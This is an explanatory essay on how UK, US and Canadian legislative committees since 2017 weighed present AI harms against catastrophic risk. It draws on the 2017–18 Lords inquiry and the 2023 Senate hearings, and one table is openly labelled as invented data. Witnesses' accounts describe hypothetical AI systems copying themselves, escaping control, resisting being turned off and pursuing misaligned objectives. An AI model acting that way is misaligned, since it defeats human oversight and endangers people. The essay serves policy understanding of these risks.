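# What AI inquiries since 2017 show about how legislators weigh present harms against catastrophic risk

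## How committees take evidence and how a change in attention can be measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work people do by thinking, such as writing, recognising faces or planning. Since 2017, committees of the UK Parliament, the US Congress and the Canadian Parliament have questioned hundreds of witnesses about AI, who raised two rather different sets of worries, one about present harms and the other about catastrophic risk.

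Present harms are already occurring. They include discriminatory hiring software, fraud, deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people), lost jobs, and chatbots that have injured their users. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, through misuse or accident. It includes existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many of the accident scenarios involve a failure of alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. A very capable system with the wrong goals might leave people unable to correct or stop it. Nobody has observed a catastrophe of this kind, so people who warn of one rely on arguments and trends, and sceptics call the risk speculative. That is a fair description of the evidence, but it does not mean the harm is unlikely.

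On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The organisers remarked in *Statement on AI Extinction* that Microsoft executives signed but none from Meta did. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe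 risks, and that the statement was meant to show how many experts shared that concern. The sentence contains no argument, probability or policy, so its force comes from its signatories, who included Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives.

Committee records are the only way to tell whether warnings like this changed what legislators think or only what they talk about, and the three countries produce these records differently.

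### How the committees work

A UK select committee is a cross-party group of members of the elected House of Commons, the unelected House of Lords, or both. Ministers cannot be members. According to the UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, each government department has a Commons committee that scrutinises it, while a Lords special inquiry committee examines a single topic and finishes within a year. Both kinds of committee choose their own lines of inquiry.

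The committee then publishes a call for evidence, a list of the questions it wants answered. Anyone may reply, and the replies become the written evidence. Members and their staff read them and often choose witnesses from among the people who replied. The answers witnesses give in public are the oral evidence. According to the House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022), committees also use the written submissions to work out what to ask, so even the first question of the first session may draw on something a member has read.

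At the end of an inquiry, the committee usually publishes a report with recommendations. It cannot make anyone follow them, but the government has committed to replying within two months. Replies often take longer, according to *Select committees*, an explainer by the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Chairs seek a report that every member will endorse, so a British report tends to show what the whole committee could accept. A general election stops all open Commons inquiries.

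A US congressional hearing is looser, often a single session that isn't part of an inquiry. The chair, who comes from the majority party, decides whether to hold it. Before anyone testifies, staff write the chair a memorandum on the scope, possible witnesses, political considerations and expected outcome. The outcome may be the hearing alone, a printed committee document or legislation. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, includes this memorandum in its checklist for Senate staff.

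Witnesses testify only by invitation. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) explains that Senate committees generally try for a range of views but may invite only people who share one view. The minority party can demand a day for its own witnesses but seldom does so formally, because the two parties usually agree on the list. Witnesses submit written testimony, make a statement and answer questions, which staff often draft, according to the Congressional Research Service. Committees don't issue a public call for evidence or have to publish a report, and the executive branch doesn't have to respond. If a hearing leads to anything, it is usually a bill.

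Canadian practice is closer to the British. Standing committees are permanent, and the House of Commons of Canada's *Committees* says they can start any study within their mandate. Members give the committee's clerk lists of suggested witnesses, the committee selects from them, and any person or organisation may send in a written brief, according to the House of Commons of Canada. One MP, in a debate recorded on openparliament.ca, said that by custom each party's witnesses are heard in proportion to its seats on the committee. Members can attach a dissenting opinion to the final report, which makes Canadian reports more useful than British ones for seeing who disagreed. The government replies only if the committee asks. Under the Government of Canada's *Guidelines for Preparing Government Responses to Parliamentary Committee Reports* (2023), it then has 120 days to answer, either point by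 point or with a general letter.

### Attention, updating and commitment

After hearing a witness, a legislator may shift their attention, update their beliefs or make a commitment, and people tend to confuse these. Attention is which subjects a legislator gives questions, speeches and report space to. Updating is changing how likely one thinks something is in response to evidence. Commitment is a public act that binds a legislator to a view, such as a recommendation, a bill or a signature like Lieu's.

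Updating has an exact form. Take a member who gives a 5% chance to some claim, say that a company will lose control of an AI system within twenty years. In odds that is 1 to 19. The member then hears evidence that is four times likelier to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, is to multiply the odds by that factor:

1/19 × 4 = 4/19, and 4/(4 + 19) ≈ 17%

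The member has more than tripled the estimate but still thinks the claim is probably false, and might ask no new questions. A colleague whose estimate stays at 5% might ask about little except the risk of disaster, having decided that even that chance deserves the committee's time.

The result depends heavily on the factor of four, which depends on how the committee gathered its evidence. If the chair invited only people who signed the extinction statement, the member will hear a warning whether or not the claim is true. The warning alone then has a factor of about one, and the member's estimate should stay at 5% unless the witnesses bring facts or arguments the member did not have.

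### Reading a shift from the record

Members rarely state a probability, so records show their attention and commitments directly, but changes in their beliefs have to be inferred. For a British inquiry, the best baseline is the call for evidence, because the committee writes it before hearing from anyone. It can then be compared with the members' questions in the first session, their questions in the last, and the recommendations. An American hearing has no call for evidence, so the chair's opening statement has to serve as the baseline.

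Researchers compare these stages by coding, which means sorting each question or passage by subject. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) coded the reports of the 18 US state AI committees that had published them. For each sector, such as health or education, they scored the discussion of risks 0 if it was absent, 1 if it came up in passing, and 2 if it had its own section or was developed with definitions, examples or recommendations. Benefits, scored the same way, came out higher. They also counted every mention of a risk, however brief. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 61% of the reports, misinformation in 44%, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in 13%. No report mentioned the possibility of AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, while 48% of the research documents used for comparison did. The researchers acknowledge that this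 gap is somewhat inflated because those documents were chosen for being catalogues of AI risk. A finished report also cannot show by itself whether anyone's attention changed.

Members' questions can be used to measure a change in attention. *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of members' questions and witnesses' answers from 16,130 congressional hearings, shows that these exchanges can be extracted at scale, although its transcripts stop in April 2022. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) hand-coded passages of one to six lines from six Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach was looking for beliefs that senators and witnesses shared, so the coding does not compare early hearings with later ones, though it could be used to do so.

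Here is how such a comparison would look. The figures are invented, for an imaginary committee that spent a year on AI.

| Stage (invented data) | Items coded | Present harms | Catastrophic risk | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the call for evidence | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Members' questions, first session | 40 | 22 | 2 | 16 |
| Members' questions, last session | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
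| Recommendations in the report | 20 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

Attention to catastrophic risk rose from 5% of questions to 30%, but commitment hardly rose, with only one recommendation in twenty addressing it. The rise in questions may partly reflect who asked them and who answered. If one member asked both of the early questions and nine of the twelve late ones, the rest of the committee went from none to three, and most of the apparent shift is due to that member's persistence. Members also ask the head of an AI company different things from what they ask a consumer group, so the fair comparison is between sessions with similar witnesses.

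The fall in questions about present harms, from 22 to 16, is weak support for the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. A session has a fixed length, so any new subject must displace something. In this example, four of the ten extra questions replaced questions on other subjects.

### Who chose the witnesses

A shift in a committee's attention is hard to attribute to persuasion by witnesses, mainly because members choose whom they hear. A chair who already worries about extinction invites witnesses who will talk about it, and the transcript then looks as if the witnesses had raised the worry.

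The fullest data on committee witnesses come from Ban, Park and You's *How Are Politicians Informed?*, which covers 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018 and sorts their 755,540 witnesses by affiliation. Federal officials made up a quarter of witnesses, think tanks and universities about 8%, and citizens without an organisation under 3%. The three political scientists then estimated how much analytical information (falsifiable statements about the policy at hand) each type of witness provides, using the share of certain keywords in the testimony. Officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and religious representatives lowest. Officials used only about 32 more keywords than citizens in an average testimony of 1,923 words, and counting keywords is a crude way to measure analysis.

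Ban and colleagues found that, in House hearings on legislation, committees called more officials and researchers when there was no bill yet. Once there was a bill, they turned to trade associations, unions and membership groups, whose views help to show whether it can pass. When the president and the House majority belonged to different parties, the share of officials fell by 2.6 percentage points and the share of researchers rose by two. After the Republican majority abolished Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the two committees that had relied on it most cut their share of research witnesses by at least 24%. They did not replace the lost expertise with more outside experts because staff cuts had left fewer people to find them.

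The data end in 2018 and cover one country, so they cannot settle what happened in any particular AI hearing. They do suggest that evidence of members learning is easier to find in hearings without a bill than in hearings on a bill the members are trying to sell. Even then, the evidence can be ambiguous. *Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal telling witnesses at an AI hearing in September 2023 that he could "tie the proposals to specific comments" by Altman and others who had testified. It takes this as a sign that testimony is useful to lawmakers. That may be right, but a senator could say the same after inviting witnesses because their comments would support his proposals.

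British committees gather evidence more widely through open calls, though they too decide whom to question. PSA Parliaments' *What does evidence mean to MPs and officials* (2020) reports that people often see hearings as a theatrical performance. Some signs of a change in attention are harder to explain by the choice of witnesses. A member may take up a worry that only the other party's witness raised, repeat a particular fact from a witness, or ask something at odds with their own earlier speeches. A report may make a recommendation on a subject missing from the call for evidence.

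The other obstacle is that events between sessions also change what legislators talk about. *Hearings on the Hill* counts only two congressional hearings that mentioned the word "coronavirus" in 2019, five in January 2020, 39 in February, and more than fifty in the first two weeks of March. The increase came from the pandemic rather than from any witness. Likewise, the extinction statement appeared two weeks after Altman first testified to the Senate, so a senator who brought up extinction that summer could have got the idea from a newspaper.

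### Kinds of evidence

Witnesses also give committees different kinds of evidence, and selection and timing distort some kinds more than others. The extinction statement is an example of expert authority, which is evidence that rests on who holds a view. Such evidence takes seconds to deliver, and a chair can usually find an expert for the other side.

Personal testimony is a witness's account of harm to themselves or their family. When Kristen Bride and Emma Lembke appeared at a Senate hearing on children's online safety in February 2023, Senator Dick Durbin introduced them as people "personally impacted by this issue". Witnesses like these score low on analytical information, but experiments with US state legislators have found that a story can engage them as much as expert information. Marc Geddes of the University of Edinburgh, who studied British select committees during a year's fellowship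 at Parliament, found a growing emphasis on lived experience there too. Personal testimony favours present harms because a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims who can testify.

A laboratory demonstration is a test or live display in which a model behaves dangerously under controlled conditions. Members can see the behaviour for themselves, but can dispute whether it would occur outside the test. Insider disclosure comes from current or former staff of AI companies who describe what they saw there. One of the six hearings that Leach coded was devoted to insiders, including Helen Toner, formerly on OpenAI's board, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly a researcher at Google. Insiders know things that an outside expert can only guess at, but a committee has few ways to check what they say.

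An incident is a harmful or alarming event involving AI outside the intended limits of a staged test. Committee chairs cannot schedule incidents, so they are less subject to selection than any testimony. But when an incident occurs between two sessions, it is hard to tell how much of the change in the second session was due to the witnesses.

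## The House of Lords inquiry of 2017–18

On 29 June 2017 the House of Lords appointed thirteen of its members "to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in artificial intelligence". The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, published its report on 16 April 2018, five years before the extinction statement. Few people had then used a chatbot that could hold a proper conversation. The inquiry is a useful starting point because members had no recent shock to react to, and warnings of catastrophe came mostly from newspapers and a few university centres.

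### What the committee asked and whom it heard

The House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2018) reprints the committee's call for evidence, issued on 19 July 2017. Five of its eleven questions concern harms or disputes that had already begun: jobs and privacy, who gains least from AI, data monopolies, ethics, and "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can explain. The other six cover the state of the technology, public understanding, industry, government and foreign examples. The committee did not ask about losing control of AI or about superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans in nearly every relevant field), though respondents could raise these topics when answering its question about how AI would develop over 5, 10 and 20 years. But it asked for "pragmatic solutions" and practical examples, in no more than six pages.

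The committee received 223 written submissions and questioned 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December 2017. According to the House of Lords' *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, the witnesses included computer scientists, lawyers, investors, journalists, privacy campaigners, regulators, two ministers, and representatives of companies such as IBM and the online grocer Ocado. Two sessions dealt mainly with health data, one with cyber security and one with defence. The witness best known for warning about superintelligence was Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had published a book on the subject in 2014.

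### What witnesses said about general AI

Bostrom appeared in the first session, on 10 October, with two computer scientists, Dame Wendy Hall of Southampton and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. UK Parliament's notice *Academics and journalists give the 'big picture' on AI* (2017) described them as experts on the "big picture". The committee had sent them its questions beforehand, and Clement-Jones opened by asking for the biggest opportunities and risks "over the coming decade". Bostrom kept to that period, talking about better search engines, self-driving cars, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hall remarked that most of his examples were "pretty negative".

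Two members then brought up general AI, a machine with the whole range of human intellectual abilities. Viscount Ridley, a Conservative peer and science writer, noted that Wooldridge's written evidence reported essentially no progress towards it. Wooldridge replied that general AI was the dream of conscious, self-aware machines, and that it was "not in sight at the moment", though not impossible. Lord Giddens, a sociologist, doubted that it was possible, citing the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone follows rules for answering Chinese messages without understanding them. Bostrom answered that newer systems had changed the problem. An old program might use the letter A to stand for an apple it could not recognise, he said, whereas a newer one learns what apples look like from pictures, and a robot could go on to handle real ones.

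Giddens said the issue mattered for, among other things, how far AI would "intrude into job markets". Nobody in the session mentioned extinction or loss of control. Bostrom came closest when the Bishop of Oxford asked about ethics and regulation. Bostrom spoke of "more radical visions of what will happen if one really succeeds" and wanted an early commitment that AI should benefit all of humanity. He added that this was not relevant to current systems and was "not a law we are going to put in place next year". Ridley had debated with Bostrom in Mexico the year before and probably knew the stronger argument, but he asked whether Britain could attract researchers by settling the ethics early, as it had done for reproductive technologies.

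Wooldridge explains in his own account, *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*, that he wanted to dispel "some of the crazier ideas circulating" and that his own worries were unemployment, privacy and autonomous weapons. The committee had invited him on the strength of his written evidence, so it already knew his views on general AI.

Eight members visited DeepMind, the London AI company, in September, where Demis Hassabis and his colleagues told them they wanted to build the first general-purpose learning machine, able to adapt to any task. They also said that nobody could fully comprehend the capabilities of the systems people might create, and worried about premature regulation. In Cambridge in November, Sarah Dillon of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence told six members that malevolent machines were not the real issue, and that she was more concerned about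 incompetent systems and systems whose values were not sufficiently aligned to society. The second concern is close to the alignment problem, but the committee's note records no discussion of what would happen if such a system were very powerful.

The committee met several specialists in long-term risk, but they too said rather little about extinction. Researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk spoke that day about hackers and the danger of an AI arms race. The centre's written submission, which Beard (2017) published as *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, opened with the benefits of AI and how society should distribute them. They may have thought the committee would be more receptive to nearer problems.

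Ridley expressed his doubts about alarming forecasts in November, at the session on cyber security. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute expected attackers to be using AI-driven weapons within five to ten years. Ridley recalled "pretty blood-curdling presentations" from 10 or 15 years earlier, which had predicted that computer viruses would make computing impossible. He said this had not happened and asked whether there was a lesson in that. Briers drew a different lesson, that government bodies and companies such as Apple had worked to avoid the problem. A prediction may fail because the alarm was false or because people acted on it, and these explanations call for opposite responses to the next alarm.

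### How the report treated general AI

The committee mostly excluded general AI through its definition of terms. In its report "artificial intelligence" means narrow AI unless stated otherwise, because progress had been in narrow systems and these would probably affect people most. It found "little to no progress" on general AI, citing only Wooldridge's written evidence. But Wooldridge had told members that by general AI he meant conscious machines, while the committee's own definition requires only broad cognitive abilities, real or convincingly simulated. A lack of progress towards consciousness is weak evidence of a lack of progress towards broad ability, and a machine could escape human control without being conscious.

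The other passage on the subject, in a chapter about public understanding, contains an early version of the distraction argument. Witnesses, including the academic John Naughton and the AI researcher Toby Walsh, complained that attention was going to "threats which are still remote", such as superintelligence, instead of more immediate problems. Many of those who thought the public was too negative about AI worked on it themselves, and some feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. But the committee also reported witnesses who blamed researchers for overselling their work, and it advised the government against trying to promote an entirely positive picture of AI.

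In the summary of its report, the committee wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The contents list gives a rough idea of which risks it meant.

| Subject | In the call for evidence? | Pages in the report (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and retraining | Yes | 8 |
| Autonomous weapons | No | 5 |
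| Data monopolies | Yes | 3 |
| Prejudice in AI systems | Partly, under "diversity" | 3 |
| Criminal misuse | Partly, under "cyber security" | 3 |
| General AI and superintelligence | No | No section of its own |

The report spends another eight pages on access to data, so it covers the power of large technology companies at greater length than the row on monopolies suggests. The committee asked the government and the competition regulator to review those companies' control of data. It also recommended audits of the datasets behind AI systems, more money for retraining, and a rule requiring applicants for research funding to consider how others might misuse their work.

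The committee's report gave autonomous weapons five pages although the call for evidence had not mentioned them, so the committee's attention to them may have grown during the inquiry. Wooldridge raised them in the first session. He described a cheap drone carrying explosive, a camera and a tiny computer, which would fly at any human being it recognised, and said a smart master's student could build one. The committee later questioned the roboticist Noel Sharkey, an army officer and the defence company Thales, though it may have planned that session all along. Still, the call for evidence had not mentioned general AI either, and weapons, which a witness could describe in terms of parts already on sale, got a section.

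The committee also proposed five principles for an AI code, one of which would deny AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". UK Human Rights Blog's *Can we build AI that doesn't turn on us?* (2018) highlighted this principle and interpreted the code as a response to machines surpassing human intelligence. But the committee had limited its inquiry to narrow AI, so it was more likely thinking of weapons and fraud.

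Another principle, which Rutland quoted in *UK can 'lead way on ethical AI'*, was that AI should be developed "for the common good". Bostrom's institute had asked the government for a commitment in almost those words, and Ridley had read the request aloud. The phrase is common, so the similarity is weak evidence of influence, but the request was also easy for a committee to grant.

### Likelihood, timing or what a committee can act on

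The committee set long-term risk aside mainly because of timing, as the phrases "still remote" and "little to no progress" show. "Out of kilter with reality" sounds like a claim about likelihood, but the committee did not argue that a catastrophe would be improbable if general AI did arrive. Wooldridge had accepted that general AI was possible. Giddens's objection would have been a reason to think it impossible, but the committee did not use it when discussing general AI.

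The committee had a decent case on timing. Its report's history of the field describes two "AI winters", periods when researchers failed to deliver what they had promised and enthusiasm collapsed, and the committee doubted that the current excitement would last indefinitely. Several witnesses expected deep learning, the method behind most recent advances, to slow down. The committee also reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the method, had warned that the deep learning revolution might be ending. Hinton signed the extinction statement five years later. The report's chapter on developing AI cites Bostrom for the point that current systems lacked common sense.

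The committee's reasoning is weak where it moves from the danger being distant to its not being real. A distant danger can still need early work if the precautions take a long time to prepare. The committee was willing to plan ahead on other matters, and wanted changes to schooling, more PhD places, and a global summit to set norms for AI. It had also asked respondents about the next 20 years, but in the opening session, with Bostrom present, Clement-Jones asked about only the next ten. In PoliticsHome's *The future of Artificial Intelligence*, Clement-Jones later contrasted a warning from Elon Musk with Mark Zuckerberg's enthusiasm, then wrote that the committee had looked beyond "forecasts of doom or unwavering optimism". This treats the warning as pessimism to correct for, when even a small chance of disaster might have justified a chapter.

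The members' focus probably also depended on what they could act on, although they did not give this as a reason. They had asked for practical solutions, and Bostrom offered no measure specific to long-term risk beyond a statement of purpose. They had no laboratory demonstration, incident or insider testimony to consider. Given this evidence, spending nine months on data, jobs and weapons was sensible, but the evidence did not support calling the other risks unreal.

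Within days, *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), from the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, criticised the committee's report for not covering superintelligence and noted that Stephen Hawking had taken the danger seriously. Hawking was a physicist, however, and the committee had heard from a working AI researcher who disagreed with him. Expert authority favoured the sceptics in 2018, but no longer did after leading AI researchers signed the extinction statement.

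### The same question in the US House

The House Science Committee's hearing of 26 June 2019 looks much like the British inquiry. In *Chairwoman Johnson's Opening Statement for AI Ethics Hearing*, Johnson (2019) mentioned the "hostile terminators" of films before turning to AI already in use. Jim Baird, the senior Republican who spoke, said the advances were in "artificial narrow intelligence", such as Siri giving directions. Anderson (2019) reported in *House Science Committee Explores the Ethical and Social Implications of AI* that Johnson wanted ethics brought into every stage of AI research.

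The four witnesses were Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Jack Clark of OpenAI, a company whose stated aim was general AI. COSSA's *House Science Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications* lists the subjects discussed as bias, work and the economy, including healthcare. COSSA represents social scientists, so its summary may lean towards their interests, but the hearing's title and both opening statements are consistent with it.

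Legislators in both countries therefore treated narrow AI as the proper subject and contrasted it with science fiction. But the House Science Committee had put general AI on its agenda exactly a year earlier. The charter for its *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) hearing gives the purpose as understanding the difference between narrow and general intelligence, and lists research on general AI and its "game-changing potential" among the topics to be examined. Members were evidently able to take up general AI when they thought of it as a research goal. Republicans ran the House in 2018 and Democrats in 2019, which may explain the change of emphasis, though two hearings are too few to tell.

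### Whether the Lords looked again

The committee could not revise its own judgement, because a Lords special inquiry committee ceases to exist once it publishes its report (UK Parliament). The government replied in June 2018, and the House debated the report on 19 November. Clement-Jones told the House that the members had reached "a high degree of unanimity" (Hansard, 2018). Lord Rees, an astronomer, began his speech by calling the report "timely and balanced" and AI "still at the baby stage" (Rees, 2018, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*), although he might have been expected to object, having helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

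In December 2020 the Lords Liaison Committee, which follows up the work of finished committees, published *No Room for Complacency*. According to the AI Standards Hub's *Reports, resolutions, and position papers*, the report was meant to examine the government's progress on the 2018 recommendations. That gave the committee little reason to reopen the question of general AI, since the summary of the 2018 report makes no recommendation about it. The Lords did not debate the follow-up until May 2022 (Hansard, 2022).

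Any rethinking happened in other committees. The Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning questioned Simon Beard of the existential-risk centre about technological risks, according to the House of Lords transcript. Another Lords committee examined AI in weapon systems. When peers debated its report, Lord Holmes, who had sat on the 2017–18 committee, said that for AI "across the piece, it is time to legislate" (*Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*). In 2018 he had endorsed the finding that AI-specific regulation was not appropriate "at this stage". He had changed his position on regulation, but his call to legislate does not show that he had changed his view of extinction.

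The older judgement persisted elsewhere. Baroness Stowell, whose committee investigated large language models, warned against caution over "far-off and improbable risks", as quoted by Burges Salmon. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws members from both Houses, has since opened a session with Hawking's prediction that AI would supersede humans. It asked what that would mean "for the human race", then turned to its witness, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

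## The US Senate hearings and forums of 2023–24

In 2018 the Lords cited a working AI researcher for the view that general AI was not in sight. Five years later, researchers at least as eminent told the US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law that it might be only years away. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. They held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI" between May 2023 and September 2024, so one can compare what the same senators raised before and after they heard the warnings.

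### May 2023: jobs, elections and songwriters

Thirteen senators came to the first hearing, on 16 May 2023, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Blumenthal began by playing remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken in a voice that software had cloned from his floor speeches. He then listed harms that he said people had already seen, including disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and fraud by impersonation. He added that perhaps his biggest nightmare was a "looming new industrial revolution" in which millions of workers might lose their jobs.

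The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery, who was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of current AI. Blumenthal quoted Altman's written description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested to him, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman responded by talking about jobs. Marcus remarked that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman then said the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" in a lot of different ways, but did not name one. Blumenthal thanked him and called on Hawley. Blumenthal had interpreted a warning about extinction as one about jobs, a harm he already worried about, and Altman did not correct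 him.

Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or "more like the atom bomb". His other questions were about models that predict public opinion and could manipulate voters. Late in the hearing he listed harms: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and the degradation of elections. He said the job losses were not speculative, because IBM had announced that 7,800 people might lose their jobs to AI. He asked whether he had missed anything but did not wait for an answer.

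Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about a crowded polling station, and it gave a made-up address for voters to go to. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked how songwriters would be paid when a model imitated Garth Brooks. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, came closest to addressing catastrophic risk. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might, on purpose or by accident, use AI "to kill all of us", and to name two or three reforms. Altman proposed an agency to license models above a certain level of capability, independent audits, and safety tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape. Kennedy asked for the details in writing.

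Several members liked the idea of an agency. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, said that nobody may build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, said he had concluded that Congress had to create an agency. Blumenthal was warier. "For every success story in Government regulation, you can think of five failures," he said. Near the end of the hearing, Marcus said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman said it was right to spend most of the time on current risks, but asked that some time also go to the more capable systems to come.

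### What the July witnesses argued

Ten weeks later, on 25 July, Blumenthal's tone had changed before any witness spoke. In the July transcript, also titled *Oversight of A.I* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), he said the word he kept hearing in Connecticut and around the country was "scary". He told people about cures for diseases, but "what rivets their attention is the science fiction image" of a device out of control, copying itself and perhaps creating viruses. He said the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced those nightmares, and he spoke of "potentially even human extinction". He had also "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency", which would research defences against AI that resisted being turned off.

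On this account, the experts told Blumenthal that a fear his constituents already had was reasonable. Other things had happened in between, including the extinction statement and the White House's announcement, four days before the hearing, of voluntary safety commitments by seven companies. Blumenthal had also talked privately with Altman and with one of the July witnesses, Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The record does not show how much each of these influenced him. He was still worried about jobs, saying, "The dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs".

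Amodei grouped the risks by when he expected them: bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems, misuse of AI for science and engineering would come next, and systems that might threaten humanity by acting on their own would come later. He focused on misuse because he thought it both near and severe. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people make biological weapons. He said people were safe partly because some of the steps need specialised knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. Models at the time could fill in some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated from this that there was a substantial risk of models filling in all of them within two to three years.

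Amodei's argument combined a test result with a projection. The senators could not inspect the result, although Amodei said that officials he had briefed found it troubling. The projection assumes that models would keep improving and that attackers are held back more by a lack of knowledge than by a lack of materials or laboratory skill. No senator asked about either assumption. Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests before release, public funding for research on testing, and protection of the AI chip supply chain.

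Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal said systems like ChatGPT had surprised him. He and many colleagues had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive "within a few years or decades". He said five years would be worrying because it would leave too little time to prepare. People might deliberately misuse such a system, or the system might develop strategies "misaligned with our values and norms". He suggested that governments could act on who has access to powerful systems, how well those systems are aligned, how capable they are, and how much they can do in the world.

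Later he estimated that the right regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". The value of that reduction depends on the starting probability, which he did not give. A senator who started at 5% would end at 0.05%, a large gain, but one who started at 0.01% would end at 0.0001% and might doubt that this justified creating an agency, so the estimate can persuade only someone who already takes the risk seriously.

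Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the fullest explanation of why a machine might escape control. In his written testimony, he said his research concerned how people could keep power, "forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us" (Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). He told the senators that the trouble starts when a developer gives a system a fixed objective that is slightly wrong, and the system pursues exactly that objective. He compared the developer to King Midas, who got what he asked for. Russell's example was social media algorithms, which companies trained to maximise clicks and which learned to do so by manipulating users and polarising societies. He said large language models are worse in one respect, because nobody knows what their objectives are. They learn by imitating people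 and have probably absorbed some human goals.

The example was well chosen, since Blumenthal and Blackburn had spent nearly four years investigating what social media does to children. Russell's remedies included a kill switch for systems that copied themselves or broke into other computers, and compulsory recall of any system that broke the rules. Recall would also give companies good reason to find out how their systems worked, because a company that could not prove its system would never misbehave again would go out of business.

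### What the senators repeated

Of the senators, Blumenthal responded most to Russell's testimony. Russell had compared humanity's neglect of a 1951 warning by Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, to sending an out-of-office reply to an email from approaching aliens. Blumenthal called the email "a siren blaring for everyone to hear". He also read back Russell's written account of the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissing atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. He then asked his first question, about the 2024 election, saying that nothing focused Congress's attention better than an election.

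He turned to catastrophic risk in the second round. He said superhuman AI made him think of a machine that could decide "on its own" to develop a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water, and he asked whether defences were possible. Later he asked about Russell's kill switch, requiring companies to report dangerous incidents, and freely downloadable models that nobody could withdraw.

He was less receptive to the open letter that had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. "I don't think it's going to happen," he said, comparing the industry to the Gold Rush, in which "there are no rules" and few law enforcers. He was predicting how companies and politicians would act, and gave no reason why a pause would be a bad idea. Hawley had been more open to a pause in May, when he asked whether one might help to develop safety standards. Nobody argued for a pause in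 July, including Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the letter.

Hawley drew different concerns from the same testimony. He said the "true nightmare" was AI in the hands of one, two or three corporations and a few governments. He questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic. When Russell described disinformation tailored to each voter, Hawley asked what Google could do with such a tool inside its search engine. After Amodei advised protecting the supply chain, Hawley asked what would happen to AI if China invaded Taiwan, where a large share of the chips are made. He also read out the wages of Kenyan workers who had screened violent text for OpenAI.

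| Senator | Main subjects in May 2023 | Main subjects in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal | Accuracy of chatbots, jobs, privacy, doubts about an agency | Elections, superhuman AI, kill switches, a new agency |
| Hawley | Manipulation of voters, the right to sue, a pause | Corporate control, Taiwan, pay and conditions of AI workers |
| Klobuchar | False polling information, payment for local news | Fake election videos, telephone scams, access to platform data |
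| Blackburn | Songwriters' rights, privacy | Songwriters' rights, privacy |

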